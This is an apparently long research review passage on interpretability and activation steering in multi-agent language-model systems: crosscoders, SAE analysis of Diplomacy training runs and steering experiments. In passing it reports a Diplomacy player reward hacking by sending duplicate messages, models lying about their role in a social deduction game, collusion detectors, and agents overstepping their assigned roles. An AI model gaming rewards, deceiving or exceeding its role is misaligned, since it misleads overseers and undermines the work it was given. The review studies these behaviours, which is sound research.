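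Suppose a feature has a true size of 1 in a chat model and 0.4 in its base model. Suppose also that training chooses the length x of each model's direction to minimise (s − x)² + x, where s is the feature's true size in that model. The best x is s − 0.5, or zero if that is negative, so the chat model's direction gets a length of 0.5 and the base model's gets zero. R then indicates that the feature is unique to the chat model, even though the base model has it at 40% of the strength.

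The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. For a single feature with directions in both models, the penalty is f‖d_A‖ + f‖d_B‖. It is the same for two features that each belong to one model, so training does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To check a suspicious feature, they take its direction in the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the two multiples is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the example it would be 0.4. For Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the penalised crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model failed this check. When they replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, most passed. SharedSAE, the common-space SAE and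 the gated design all use such a limit, so they should avoid this problem.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model because they found that crosscoders learn shared features first and tend to miss model-specific ones. On artificial data with known features, this found more of the real differences but also produced more false ones. With Llama and Qwen, they reserved 5% of the dictionary, or at least 6,500 features, and training fills those places whether or not the models differ that much. They report that most of these features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

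A few features did prove specific to one model. Steering with one feature from Qwen's part of the dictionary made Qwen's answers about China either more or less favourable to the Communist Party, but had almost no effect in Llama. That feature appeared in all five training runs, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four. These results show only that the other model has no matching direction for the concept, and it may still have the concept.

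Comparing a model with a copy of itself would show how many features appear model-specific by chance. For example, a researcher could train the same crosscoder on two copies of Llama, after rotating the second copy's activations so that the match isn't obvious. If 400 features tested as model-specific in the Llama–Qwen comparison and 300 did with the two copies, only about 100 would need explaining. The threshold for R may need similar calibration. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two quite different architectures and found no clear gap between shared and model-specific features.

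A feature can also seem shared when it isn't. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, studied crosscoders that combine eight layers of one model. When they deleted one layer's input at a time, they found that a typical feature depended on only about two layers, though the lengths of its directions made it seem to belong to nearly all eight. The same could happen across models. In the promise example, an encoder that used A's first entry and ignored B would make equally good copies and give the same R, but the feature would no longer reflect what B had represented. SharedSAE guards against this by testing each model alone.

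### Agents that read different text

SharedSAE, the common-space SAE and the Llama–Qwen crosscoder all learned from models reading the same text at the same point, but agents in a conversation read different contexts. The original papers include no tests on agents in conversation, and no other study seems to have run any.

A dictionary that works for one model at a time can at least be applied to each agent separately, but the results are hard to interpret. If a seller running on Qwen has a "threat" feature active more often than a buyer running on Llama, the cause could be the role or the model. To tell which, a researcher could swap the contexts, having Qwen read the buyer's and Llama read the seller's without generating anything. If the feature is active for whichever model reads the seller's context, the role explains the difference.

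The dictionary may also lack features for negotiation or deception, because its training text contained little of either. Training on agents' transcripts would help, but an ordinary crosscoder would still need the agents' different contexts to be paired. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026), in *CHRONOLENS*, show that crosscoders can be trained without identical text. To study how parliamentary language changed, they trained crosscoders on sentences from five languages, matched only by length. The resulting features tracked measured changes in language much better than an ordinary SAE's did (a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.28). But with unrelated sentences, nothing requires a feature to mean the same thing in each language. Pairing two agents' activations by round would have a similar weakness, although the agents would at least be discussing the same subject. It would be safer to run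 every agent's transcript through every model and train on the resulting activations.

### Are dictionaries necessary?

The case for dictionaries depends on individual neurons being hard to interpret, which some researchers now dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Most neurons in the model's last layer had seemed impossible to interpret, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret once the model had later architectural improvements, with the same size and training data.

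Research on language models gives this view some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, since a neuron that never adds two concepts at once could still add different ones at different times.

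*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests that dictionary features are often the model's own neurons. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. When researchers trained million-feature transcoders from different random starting values, only about 22,000 features recurred, close to the 20,480 neurons they counted in the original model. In most of the settings they tried, more than half of the recurring features were neurons.

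The opposing case is partly about scale. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that few neurons matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated their test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the full account of a single token might still be too long to read. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of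 leading models.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

For a group of agents with the same weights, using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid the worry about an SAE's training text, because there would be no SAE to train. Neurons don't help with groups that mix models, since neuron 512 in Llama is no more related to neuron 512 in Qwen than the two SAE features are to each other. Researchers could instead compare neurons by the words they promote, which different models have in common. Molinari and Bettineschi's collusion detector already describes activations in terms of words, though only for groups whose agents all ran the same model. This comparison would need no shared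 dictionary, but it would miss anything that a model represents but is unlikely to say.

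## What can sparse autoencoders find in records of many agents interacting?

Researchers can compare agents built on different models, without a dictionary shared across those models, by running all the agents' text through one model and using a single SAE to describe that model's activations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate in private and then all move at once.

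### One model plays and another reads

The player was Qwen3-235B, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The player kept improving in one training run and stalled in another. Each trajectory, the record of one game from the player's side, has around 50,000 tokens. Yan and colleagues took 36 trajectories from each of the first 25 batches of both runs, 1,800 in all.

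The researchers had Gemma 3 27B, which was not one of the players, read the trajectories, and used an existing SAE with about 262,000 features to break down its activations at one layer. They kept only the tokens the player wrote, summed each feature's activations over a trajectory, and calculated the Spearman correlation between this total and the batch number. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 for a feature whose total always rises with training and −1 for one whose total always falls. They repeated the analysis with reward in place of the batch number, and with the difference between the two runs.

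Single features are often too narrow or noisy to reveal much about behaviour, so the researchers added a step they call Meta-Autointerp. A language model reads passages where each of the most correlated features is active, describes the feature, and rates how interesting it is from 1 to 5. The researchers usually drop features rated below 3. A second pass sorts the rest into four to eight themes, keeping rising and falling features apart, and writes a hypothesis for each theme. For example, features for "our", "work together" and "I propose" might lead to the hypothesis "alliance-building language increases with training".

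For comparison, a language model summarised each trajectory, then condensed each batch's 36 summaries into one, and finally proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries.

### What changed during training

The SAE hypotheses mostly concerned wording. The player, as France, increasingly wrote like an emperor, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. It issued more ultimatums, proposed more formal pacts and claimed more "spheres of influence". It also switched to French, Italian and other languages more often and produced more garbled text. The summaries led to broader hypotheses about strategy, such as more hostility to Germany, more deception and fewer early eliminations.

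One feature exposed reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the task better. In some phases of the game, the player earned 0.02 points for each message it sent, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both behaviors.

Yan and colleagues also trained a classifier on 20 features to tell the two runs apart. Its AUROC reached 0.8 at batch 6, while the rewards did not diverge until batch 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, which marked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. That command was never learned in the failed run. This is useful for diagnosing the failure, but the classifier was trained to identify which run a trajectory came from, not to predict failure. With only one run of each kind, any early difference between them would have looked like a warning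 of failure.

### Did the hypotheses help anyone?

In an automated test, three language models received two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and predicted which came later, both with and without a hypothesis as a hint. Separately, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from.

| Source of hypotheses | Significantly helped the models | Developers found helpful | Developers found clear |
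|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 21% | 90% | 86% |
| Single SAE features | 45% | 63% | 72% |
| Meta-Autointerp | 90% | 85% | 83% |

The 90% figure comes from a version of the automated test that favoured the SAE hypotheses, because one passage in each pair came from the feature's strongest examples and the other was random. If the hint is that references to Napoleon increase and only one passage mentions Napoleon, a model can answer correctly whether or not the trend is real. With both passages drawn at random, the average gain from features fell only from 8 to 7 percentage points, so the sampling doesn't explain the whole benefit.

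People did much less well in a second study, in which 32 volunteers gave 277 answers to the same kind of question. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. The best, about spheres of influence, raised it by 52 points, while "less trouble with tools" lowered it by 48 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that some hypotheses, even ones that look helpful, may be worse than useless. They suggest that many behaviours are too rare or subtle to spot in short passages, and some pairs about foreign languages contained no foreign language.

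These figures are noisy because each hypothesis received only about eight answers with the hint. Someone guessing on eight questions has a 29% chance of getting at most two or at least six right. The reported changes are also all measured from the same 48% baseline, without adjusting for differences in difficulty between pairs. Average accuracy across the 18 hypotheses was almost exactly at that baseline. The study gives no evidence that the hints helped people overall, and only weak evidence about which ones did.

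The researchers also tried to improve an untrained player by adding ten behaviours to its instructions, with three sample passages for each. It averaged 43.65 over ten games, about 14% more than the 38.20 it averaged over ten games with only the standard instructions. They report a p-value of 0.006, but the same averages and spreads give about 0.05 with ten games per condition. The reported value fits 20 games per condition.

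Even if the gain is real, the SAE may not account for all of it. The researchers attribute all ten behaviours to the SAE pipeline, but two of them, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. A third group of games, played with general strategic advice of the same length, would have shown whether these particular behaviours mattered.

### Features of the reader and of the player

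If the Napoleon feature becomes more active over training, Qwen's text contains more of whatever activates that feature in Gemma, which processes the text. This doesn't show that Qwen represented itself as an emperor, or that the persona helped it win. The same result from Qwen's own activations would show that Qwen represented something related to Napoleon while playing, possibly even in games where it never wrote about him.

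Reader features support conclusions about what agents write, how this differs between groups of transcripts and how it changes over time. They need only text, so they also work for closed models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to read answers from Grok-4 and nine other leading models, and found that Grok-4 was 20 percentage points more likely than the others to clarify ambiguous questions. Finding such differences cost two to eight times less than having a language model compare the answers directly.

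A fixed reader also helps in studying training, because it always produces the same features from the same text, so any change in the features must come from the text. The player's own features can change because its text changed or because its processing did. *SAEPO* (2026) separates the two by giving a model identical text before and after training on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 features most often active before training, 94% to 97% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

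Only the player's own features can explain its behaviour, and a correlation between the two is not enough. The explanation has to be tested by changing the features inside the player, which is impossible if the features come from Gemma and the player is Qwen. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran such a test after training one SAE on a small Qwen model's activations from every stage of mathematics training. The features that grew most were about formatting. Adding them to the untrained model raised its accuracy under strict formatting rules from 5% to 19%, about as much as training had. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed much less, so this early training had mainly taught the model to present answers correctly.

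Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that correlations can be unreliable for predicting a feature's effect. When they switched off single features, correlation-based predictions got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes, were right in 91% to 97%.

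The player's features can also mislead researchers if their labels are wrong. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), models read the record of a social deduction game and then had a reason to lie about their role. Features with labels like "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive while a model lied, and only one, about secrecy, was reliably active. The features may have been poorly labeled, or the model may have represented lying in some other way.

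### Chance findings among 262,000 features

Suppose that nothing about the player's writing changed during training. If the SAE has 262,144 features and the researchers test each at the 5% level, they should still expect

262,144 × 0.05 ≈ 13,100

significant results. If 1,000 features really did change and the test caught 800 of them, about 94% of the "discoveries" would be false.

Choosing the 200 most correlated features instead of setting a threshold doesn't solve this, because some features will always rank in the top 200. Yan and colleagues drew the single features for their developer study from such a list. Trajectories in a batch all come from the same version of the player, so a cautious analyst would count each run as 25 batches rather than 900 trajectories. With 25 unrelated batch averages, the top 200 features would have correlations above 0.63 or below −0.63 by chance.

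Statistical corrections can limit such errors. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 features for a link to the sentiment of film reviews by comparing them with artificial copies that had similar correlations with one another but no link to sentiment. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false ones on average. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead limits the chance of exceeding a chosen number of false discoveries. Carlson designed the method for data with thousands of features and only a few hundred texts.

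Neither correction would make up for having only one training run. A player may develop a habit by accident, and every later version inherits it. The habit would then correlate strongly with training even if a second run never produced it. New runs could test a short list of hypotheses without losing too much statistical power. If a habit were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, the chance of it rising in all of five new runs would be 1 in 32.

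### Length, game phase and labels

Adding up activations also makes a feature's total depend on how much the player writes. If a feature activates at 1 on every hundredth token, its total rises from 100 to 150 as a trajectory grows from 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, even though the player uses the concept at the same rate. Yan and colleagues found that around 60% of features rose with training. The reward for sending messages encouraged longer output, which could produce this pattern. Jiang and colleagues instead use each feature's highest activation in a text, but a longer text has more chances to reach a high value. Dividing the total by the number of tokens would control for length better.

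Game phase causes a similar problem. A player that survives longer writes more about endgames, so endgame features rise even if its play within each phase hasn't changed. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) address this kind of problem in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* by subtracting each group's average from both the features and the outcome before looking for associations. In Diplomacy, this would compare openings with openings and endgames with endgames. The method fails if a behaviour rises in one phase and falls in another, since the two trends can cancel out. For such cases, Xu, Liu and Ai let each feature have a different effect in each group.

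Labels are another source of error because they usually come from the passages where a feature is most active, while its total over a trajectory also includes many weak activations. The "Napoleon" total could rise because the feature responds weakly to formal language in general. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels based on the strongest examples are more specific but miss more of the feature's weaker activations. To check for this, Yan and colleagues counted related keywords for some features and found that the counts followed the activations closely.

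A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new passages resembling a feature's known examples, and many interpretable features did not activate on them. The problem grew with dictionary size, which is a concern for a dictionary of 262,000 features. A feature's failure to activate is therefore poor evidence that agents avoided a behaviour.

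A clear label also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs for models with random weights often received interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. This matters more for claims about how the player works than for a reader, whose features only have to sort text usefully.

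### The cost of storing activations

The 1,800 trajectories contain roughly 90 million tokens. The table shows the estimated storage space they need, assuming four bytes of text per token and two bytes per stored number.

| What the researcher keeps | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 GB |
| Gemma's activations at one layer (5,376 numbers per token) | 970 GB |
| All 262,144 SAE entries for each token | 47,000 GB |

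Yan and colleagues stored only active features, up to 250 per token. This left about 6 billion values, or 67 per token on average. They report 114 GB of data, which must be mostly these values, since the text is so small.

Activation storage grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. If n agents each write m tokens in each of R rounds, a single reader processes nRm tokens. If all messages are public, the agents together process n²Rm tokens, because each agent reads everything. For seven agents, 20 rounds and 200 tokens per message, that is 28,000 tokens for the reader and 196,000 for the agents. At Gemma's size, storing one layer's activations would take 0.3 GB per game for the reader and 2.1 GB for the agents. Private messages between two agents need less storage, since only the sender and the recipient process them.

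Storage grows faster if each round starts with a new prompt, such as an updated map, followed by the conversation so far. The old messages then produce new activations each round, and the total becomes n²mR(R + 1)/2, about 2.1 million tokens or 22 GB per game in this example. Doubling the number of agents or rounds roughly quadruples the total. For open-weight models, a researcher can avoid most of this storage by saving the exact prompts, the text and the model version, and recomputing activations when a question comes up.

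## What does steering an agent do to its choices and to the group?

Since 2025, researchers have used steering vectors to make agents more generous, more willing to gamble and less likely to do a colleague's job. Most measured only what the steered agent said and did, and paired it with a partner that could not react.

### Building a vector for a social trait

Researchers often start from contrasting prompts. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Claude write 50 moral dilemmas. Qwen2.5-7B answered each one under ten different instructions, five that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs whose ratings matched the instructions. They averaged each answer's activations over its tokens and took the mean difference:

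v = average of (h_altruistic − h_selfish)

If the averages were (3, 1) for altruistic answers and (1, 2) for selfish ones, the vector would be (2, −1). Steering with a strength of 0.5 would add (1, −0.5) to the model's activations.

A vector can also come from a probe. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, offered Llama-3.3-70B gambles with different rewards and trained a linear probe to predict whether it would accept. They then steered along the probe direction. With an SAE, a researcher can instead look for a feature whose label fits the trait and add that feature's decoder direction. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, combines the two methods by training a probe on the strengths of SAE features. The probe gives each feature j a weight w_j, and the steering vector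 adds up the features' decoder directions d_j in those proportions:

v = Σ w_j d_j

Researchers usually choose the layer by testing several, and the best ones tend to be in the middle or later part of the network. The effect can also depend on which tokens the vector is added to. In Yap's tests on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a vector for autonomy worked when added while the model read its prompt, but had no detectable effect when added only while the model wrote. Three quarters of this model's layers carry context forward in a running summary, so the prompt may largely determine the choice before the model writes anything. Models that rely entirely on attention may behave differently.

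Steering is useful only within a range of strengths. The autonomy vector made the model act on its own more often at strengths of 2 and 3, but at 5 the model stopped using its tools altogether.

### One move against a scripted opponent

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered three small models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chojnacki put each of the 64 possible three-round histories in a prompt and measured the model's fourth move. The prompt called cooperation "green" and defection "blue", and Chojnacki used the probability of "blue" as the next word to measure the chance of defection.

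Chojnacki added and subtracted each of the 2,339 features in Gemma-2B's SAE that were active somewhere in the prompt. Without steering, Gemma-2B defected about 55% of the time. Adding a "sacrifice" feature lowered this to 22%, and subtracting it raised it to 69%. Llama-3-8B defected about 70% of the time without steering. Steering it with a feature for good and bad faith in negotiations changed this to 47% in one direction and 75% in the other. The paper's headline result, a 28-point reduction in defection, is the gap between adding and subtracting this feature. Compared with the unsteered model, the reduction is about 23 points.

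These features were picked from thousands for their effects on the same 64 histories, so their effects would probably be smaller in a new game. It's also unclear how they work. Features for the words "green" and "blue" also changed the move strongly, and a vector that simply makes one of these words more likely would look like a vector for cooperation. Swapping the meanings of the colours would help show whether a vector affects cooperation or just the choice of word. The features' labels didn't reliably predict which ones would matter. Chojnacki got 47% defection by adding a feature for "trust" and 50% by subtracting it, so that feature barely changed the move.

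The opponent's moves were part of the prompt, so no opponent reacted to the steered move. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used longer games, in which Mistral-Nemo 12B played ten rounds while steered with vectors for traits such as agreeableness. In the first setup, the opponent always defected, always cooperated or chose at random. This setup shows how readily a steered agent forgives or retaliates, but the agent can't influence the opponent's moves.

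The 2025 hackathon project that logged SAE features in the Prisoner's Dilemma used two live agents, for up to 50 rounds. The team also compared steering to prompting and found that steering generally had a stronger effect, but they judged this qualitatively from very simple games and drew no firm conclusion.

### When words and moves diverge

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector in six single-decision games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. The model also used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3 but almost never at 3, where it used "kind" about once per response.

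Subtracting the vector had a much smaller effect. At strengths below −2, the model even offered more money in two of the games. The researchers suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in activation space. Other work has found similar asymmetries, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a study in which some vectors had the opposite of their intended effect.

The model's words often changed more than its choices. In one game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation. As steering strength rose from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how altruistic the model sounded tripled, but the payment rose by only half. A forgiveness vector moved words and choices in opposite directions in several games. When the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it, stronger steering made it talk more about rebuilding confidence,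 but it sent small sums of around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the partner and focus on the possible gains.

GPT-4.1-mini both selected the training examples and rated the results, so the high ratings may partly reflect how it classifies forgiveness. The dollar amounts depend much less on its classifications. An operator who read only the messages would conclude that the forgiveness vector had worked. A live partner would receive both the warm message and the small sum, but the experiment can't show which of them the partner would respond to, because the partner existed only in the prompt. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) has a similar limitation. It uses simulated agents to study conflict between groups, but tests its hostility vector by rating the steered model's own responses, ten for each scenario and condition.

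Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects from others. These vectors changed the model's predictions of another player's generosity more reliably than the vector for its own altruism did. An operator might therefore be able to make an agent more trusting without making it more generous. That could matter in a group, where the right level of trust depends on the other agents.

### Abrupt and graded control

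A fair comparison of steering with prompting needs more than one prompt. Fan and colleagues tested several prompts in a lottery game. Forty separate agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, chose between a certain 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a reward whose size varied. The gamble is worth more on average once the reward exceeds 100 tokens. The table shows the approximate reward at which the agents switched to the gamble.

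| Method | Reward at which agents switch |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 125 |
| Prompt describing the agent as "barely risky" | No change |
| Prompt describing the agent as "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Prompt asking for reasoning first | 140 |
| Prompt with worked examples, from all cautious to all risky | 97–101 |
| SAE features, moderate strength | From 75 |
| SAE features, higher strength | 65–70 |
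| Probe direction | Anywhere from 30 to 200, as chosen |

Prompts could produce a larger change than the SAE features, but of two prompts that differed by one word, one had no effect and the other made the agents accept terrible bets. Steering allowed much finer control. After a search for the right strengths in the same game, steering with the probe direction put the switching point within about two tokens of its target on average.

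Steering may be this precise because the vector tracks the size of the reward. The unsteered model gambles when the reward is large and plays safe when it is small, so a probe can predict its choices by detecting reward size. Steering along that direction would make the model act as if the reward were larger, which would smoothly shift the point at which it starts to gamble without changing its attitude to risk. Researchers could test this by using the same vector on a choice with no stated reward, such as one between a proven and an experimental treatment.

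Prompting did better in the ultimatum game, where the agent accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens and neither player gets anything if it rejects. Without intervention, the agents began accepting at about 30 tokens. Varying the worked examples in the prompt moved this threshold gradually between about 10 and 40, while steering with the probe direction moved it between 30 and 60. The researchers count accepting a low offer as altruism, but accepting also earns more than rejecting, so a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero. The vector may therefore change how willing the agent is to accept offers rather than how altruistic it is.

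On creative tasks, good prompts raised scores more than SAE steering did. Five language models used a ten-point scale to score the agents' suggestions for using a brick. Asking the agents to reason first raised the score by 1.52 points, while SAE steering lowered it by 0.23. On a task about improving a stapler, the best prompt raised the score by 0.59 points and SAE steering raised it by 0.45. Steering along a probe direction raised brick scores from about 4.0 to 8.2 across the range of steering strengths, but GPT-5 was the only judge in that test and had also labelled the probe's training data.

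These results don't favour one method overall. Steering seems most useful when an experiment needs many intermediate levels of a trait and a prompt produces only extremes. But it requires access to the model's activations, which prompting doesn't.

### Steering a team at work

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents with different jobs write software together. These agents sometimes do each other's work. For example, a code reviewer may rewrite the program instead of commenting on it.

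To build a vector for each role, the researchers gave the model the same task with and without the role's instructions and averaged the difference in activations. They also trained a probe to estimate p, the probability that the agent is overstepping. While the agent writes, the system repeatedly applies

h ← h + αpv

With α = 1.2, an agent that appears to be overstepping (p = 0.9) gets a push of 1.08v, and one that appears to be doing its own job (p = 0.1) gets 0.12v.

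The table shows results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 software tasks. Overstepping is the share of tasks in which GPT-4o judged that at least one steered role did another role's work.

| Method | Overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Checking each response and rewriting | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
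| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Steering at constant strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 | 22,800 |
| Steering adjusted by the probe | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping, but it sometimes made agents that had been doing their own jobs produce meaningless text. Adjusting the strength reduced this damage. Putting one good and one bad example in the prompt achieved 69% of the quality gain from adjusted steering here, and 37% to 52% in three other combinations of system and model. Fine-tuning came close to steering but took nearly nine times as much computation to prepare.

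This study provides the best evidence that steering some agents can change a live group's results. The researchers steered three of ChatDev's six roles and two of MetaGPT's five, and measured quality, time and tokens for the whole team. But the steered agents may simply have written less, which would save time and tokens even if the other agents worked as before. Counting the unsteered agents' tokens separately would show whether they changed too. The results also left out overstepping by unsteered roles, which was rare in the original systems, so the study would have missed any increase. The quality score combines whether the code is complete, whether it runs and how closely it resembles the request in meaning, but it doesn't test whether the software does what the user asked.

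Role vectors depend on a written description of the job. In the 2026 conference paper *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra instead learn vectors from records of agents interacting. Their method looks for hidden factors that explain how the interaction unfolds and requires them to stay consistent over time. They tested it on γ-Bench, a set of eight classic multiplayer games introduced in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), and report consistent improvements in social and strategic performance across several families of open models. Their summary doesn't give the size of the improvements or the number of players steered. Without knowing how many players were steered, we can't conclude that a better result for a player is a better result for the group.

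### Side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour changes others. The researchers built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as initiative, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers applied these vectors at several strengths and used another model to score every response for all 67 behaviours.

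A third to a half of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These figures cover the widest range of steering strengths that left the text intact, so gentler steering would have smaller effects.

The similarity between steering vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be thorough made it admit more uncertainty, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A better method was to estimate how a vector's effect spreads through later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. This correctly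 predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, with many vectors making the model either more expansive or more terse. The tests involved one model answering prompts, but in a group this side effect would reach every agent that reads the steered agent's messages. An agent steered to be cooperative might persuade its partner because it explains itself at greater length. An experimenter could check this by steering a second agent only for length. Prompts may also have side effects, so comparing prompting with steering fairly would require scoring prompted responses for the same 67 behaviours.

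Yap's five vectors, for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, also had overlapping effects. All five made the agent ask the user for help less often. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly change one underlying tendency to act independently. But Yap counted an agent as autonomous whenever it did not ask the user anything, even if it did nothing else. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking often stopped the agent from using tools at all, so their high autonomy scores don't show that the agent became more independent.

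### Predicting a behaviour without causing it

Two of Yap's probes, for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools, were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Both used the same SAE and layer, but their directions were nearly perpendicular. At a strength of 2, the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls, not counting questions to the user, from 0.3 to 1.5 per scenario. The risk vector mainly suppressed tool use. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts risk-taking but doesn't help cause it.

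The training labels may explain this, since they recorded whether a prompt was written to encourage bold or cautious behaviour, not what the model did next. The risk probe may therefore have learned to detect a kind of prompt, as some collusion probes learned to detect the brief. Adding the probe's direction would not necessarily have the same effect as the prompt.

The contrast between the two vectors is less certain than Yap suggests. Yap reports that the risk vector never increased tool calls, but another table in the paper shows an increase of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector at the same strength. With 50 scenarios per condition, chance could explain the smaller increase, but it could also explain much of the difference between the two. The risk vector may still be another example of the causal gap. Steering evidence is also limited because a vector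 with no useful effect at one layer or strength might have one at another.

### From chat to agents

Researchers often choose a steering vector's strength in ordinary chat, but an agent works from a longer prompt with instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the same strength works in both settings when steering a model's tendency to refuse requests. Pinto steered each model at many strengths, both in chat and as an agent with placeholder tools, and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. Each curve's midpoint is the strength that produces half the maximum effect.

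| Model, steered to refuse more | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | None clear |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |

The vectors still worked in agents and reached nearly the same maximum effect, but the strength they needed changed, in a direction that depended on the model. Only Llama needed a higher strength, and its increase is no longer clearly different from zero under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. The midpoints are not comparable between models because the scale of the activations differs.

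Testing only one strength can therefore be misleading. Llama's vector had from 7% to 111% as much effect in the agent as in chat, depending on the strength, so a researcher who tried just one might conclude that the vector fails in agents or that it works slightly better in them. In another model, one apparent shift was an artefact, because the curve included strengths at which the agent's text had broken down.

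Each role in a group has a different prompt, so each might need its own steering strength. Yang and colleagues found that one strength worked for all the steered roles on a given model, though they show the comparison for only two roles. Their roles belonged to the same software project and used similar prompts. A buyer and a seller, or a colluder and an honest reviewer, may differ more.

### How many agents did researchers steer?

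Most of the evidence comes from steering one agent at a time.

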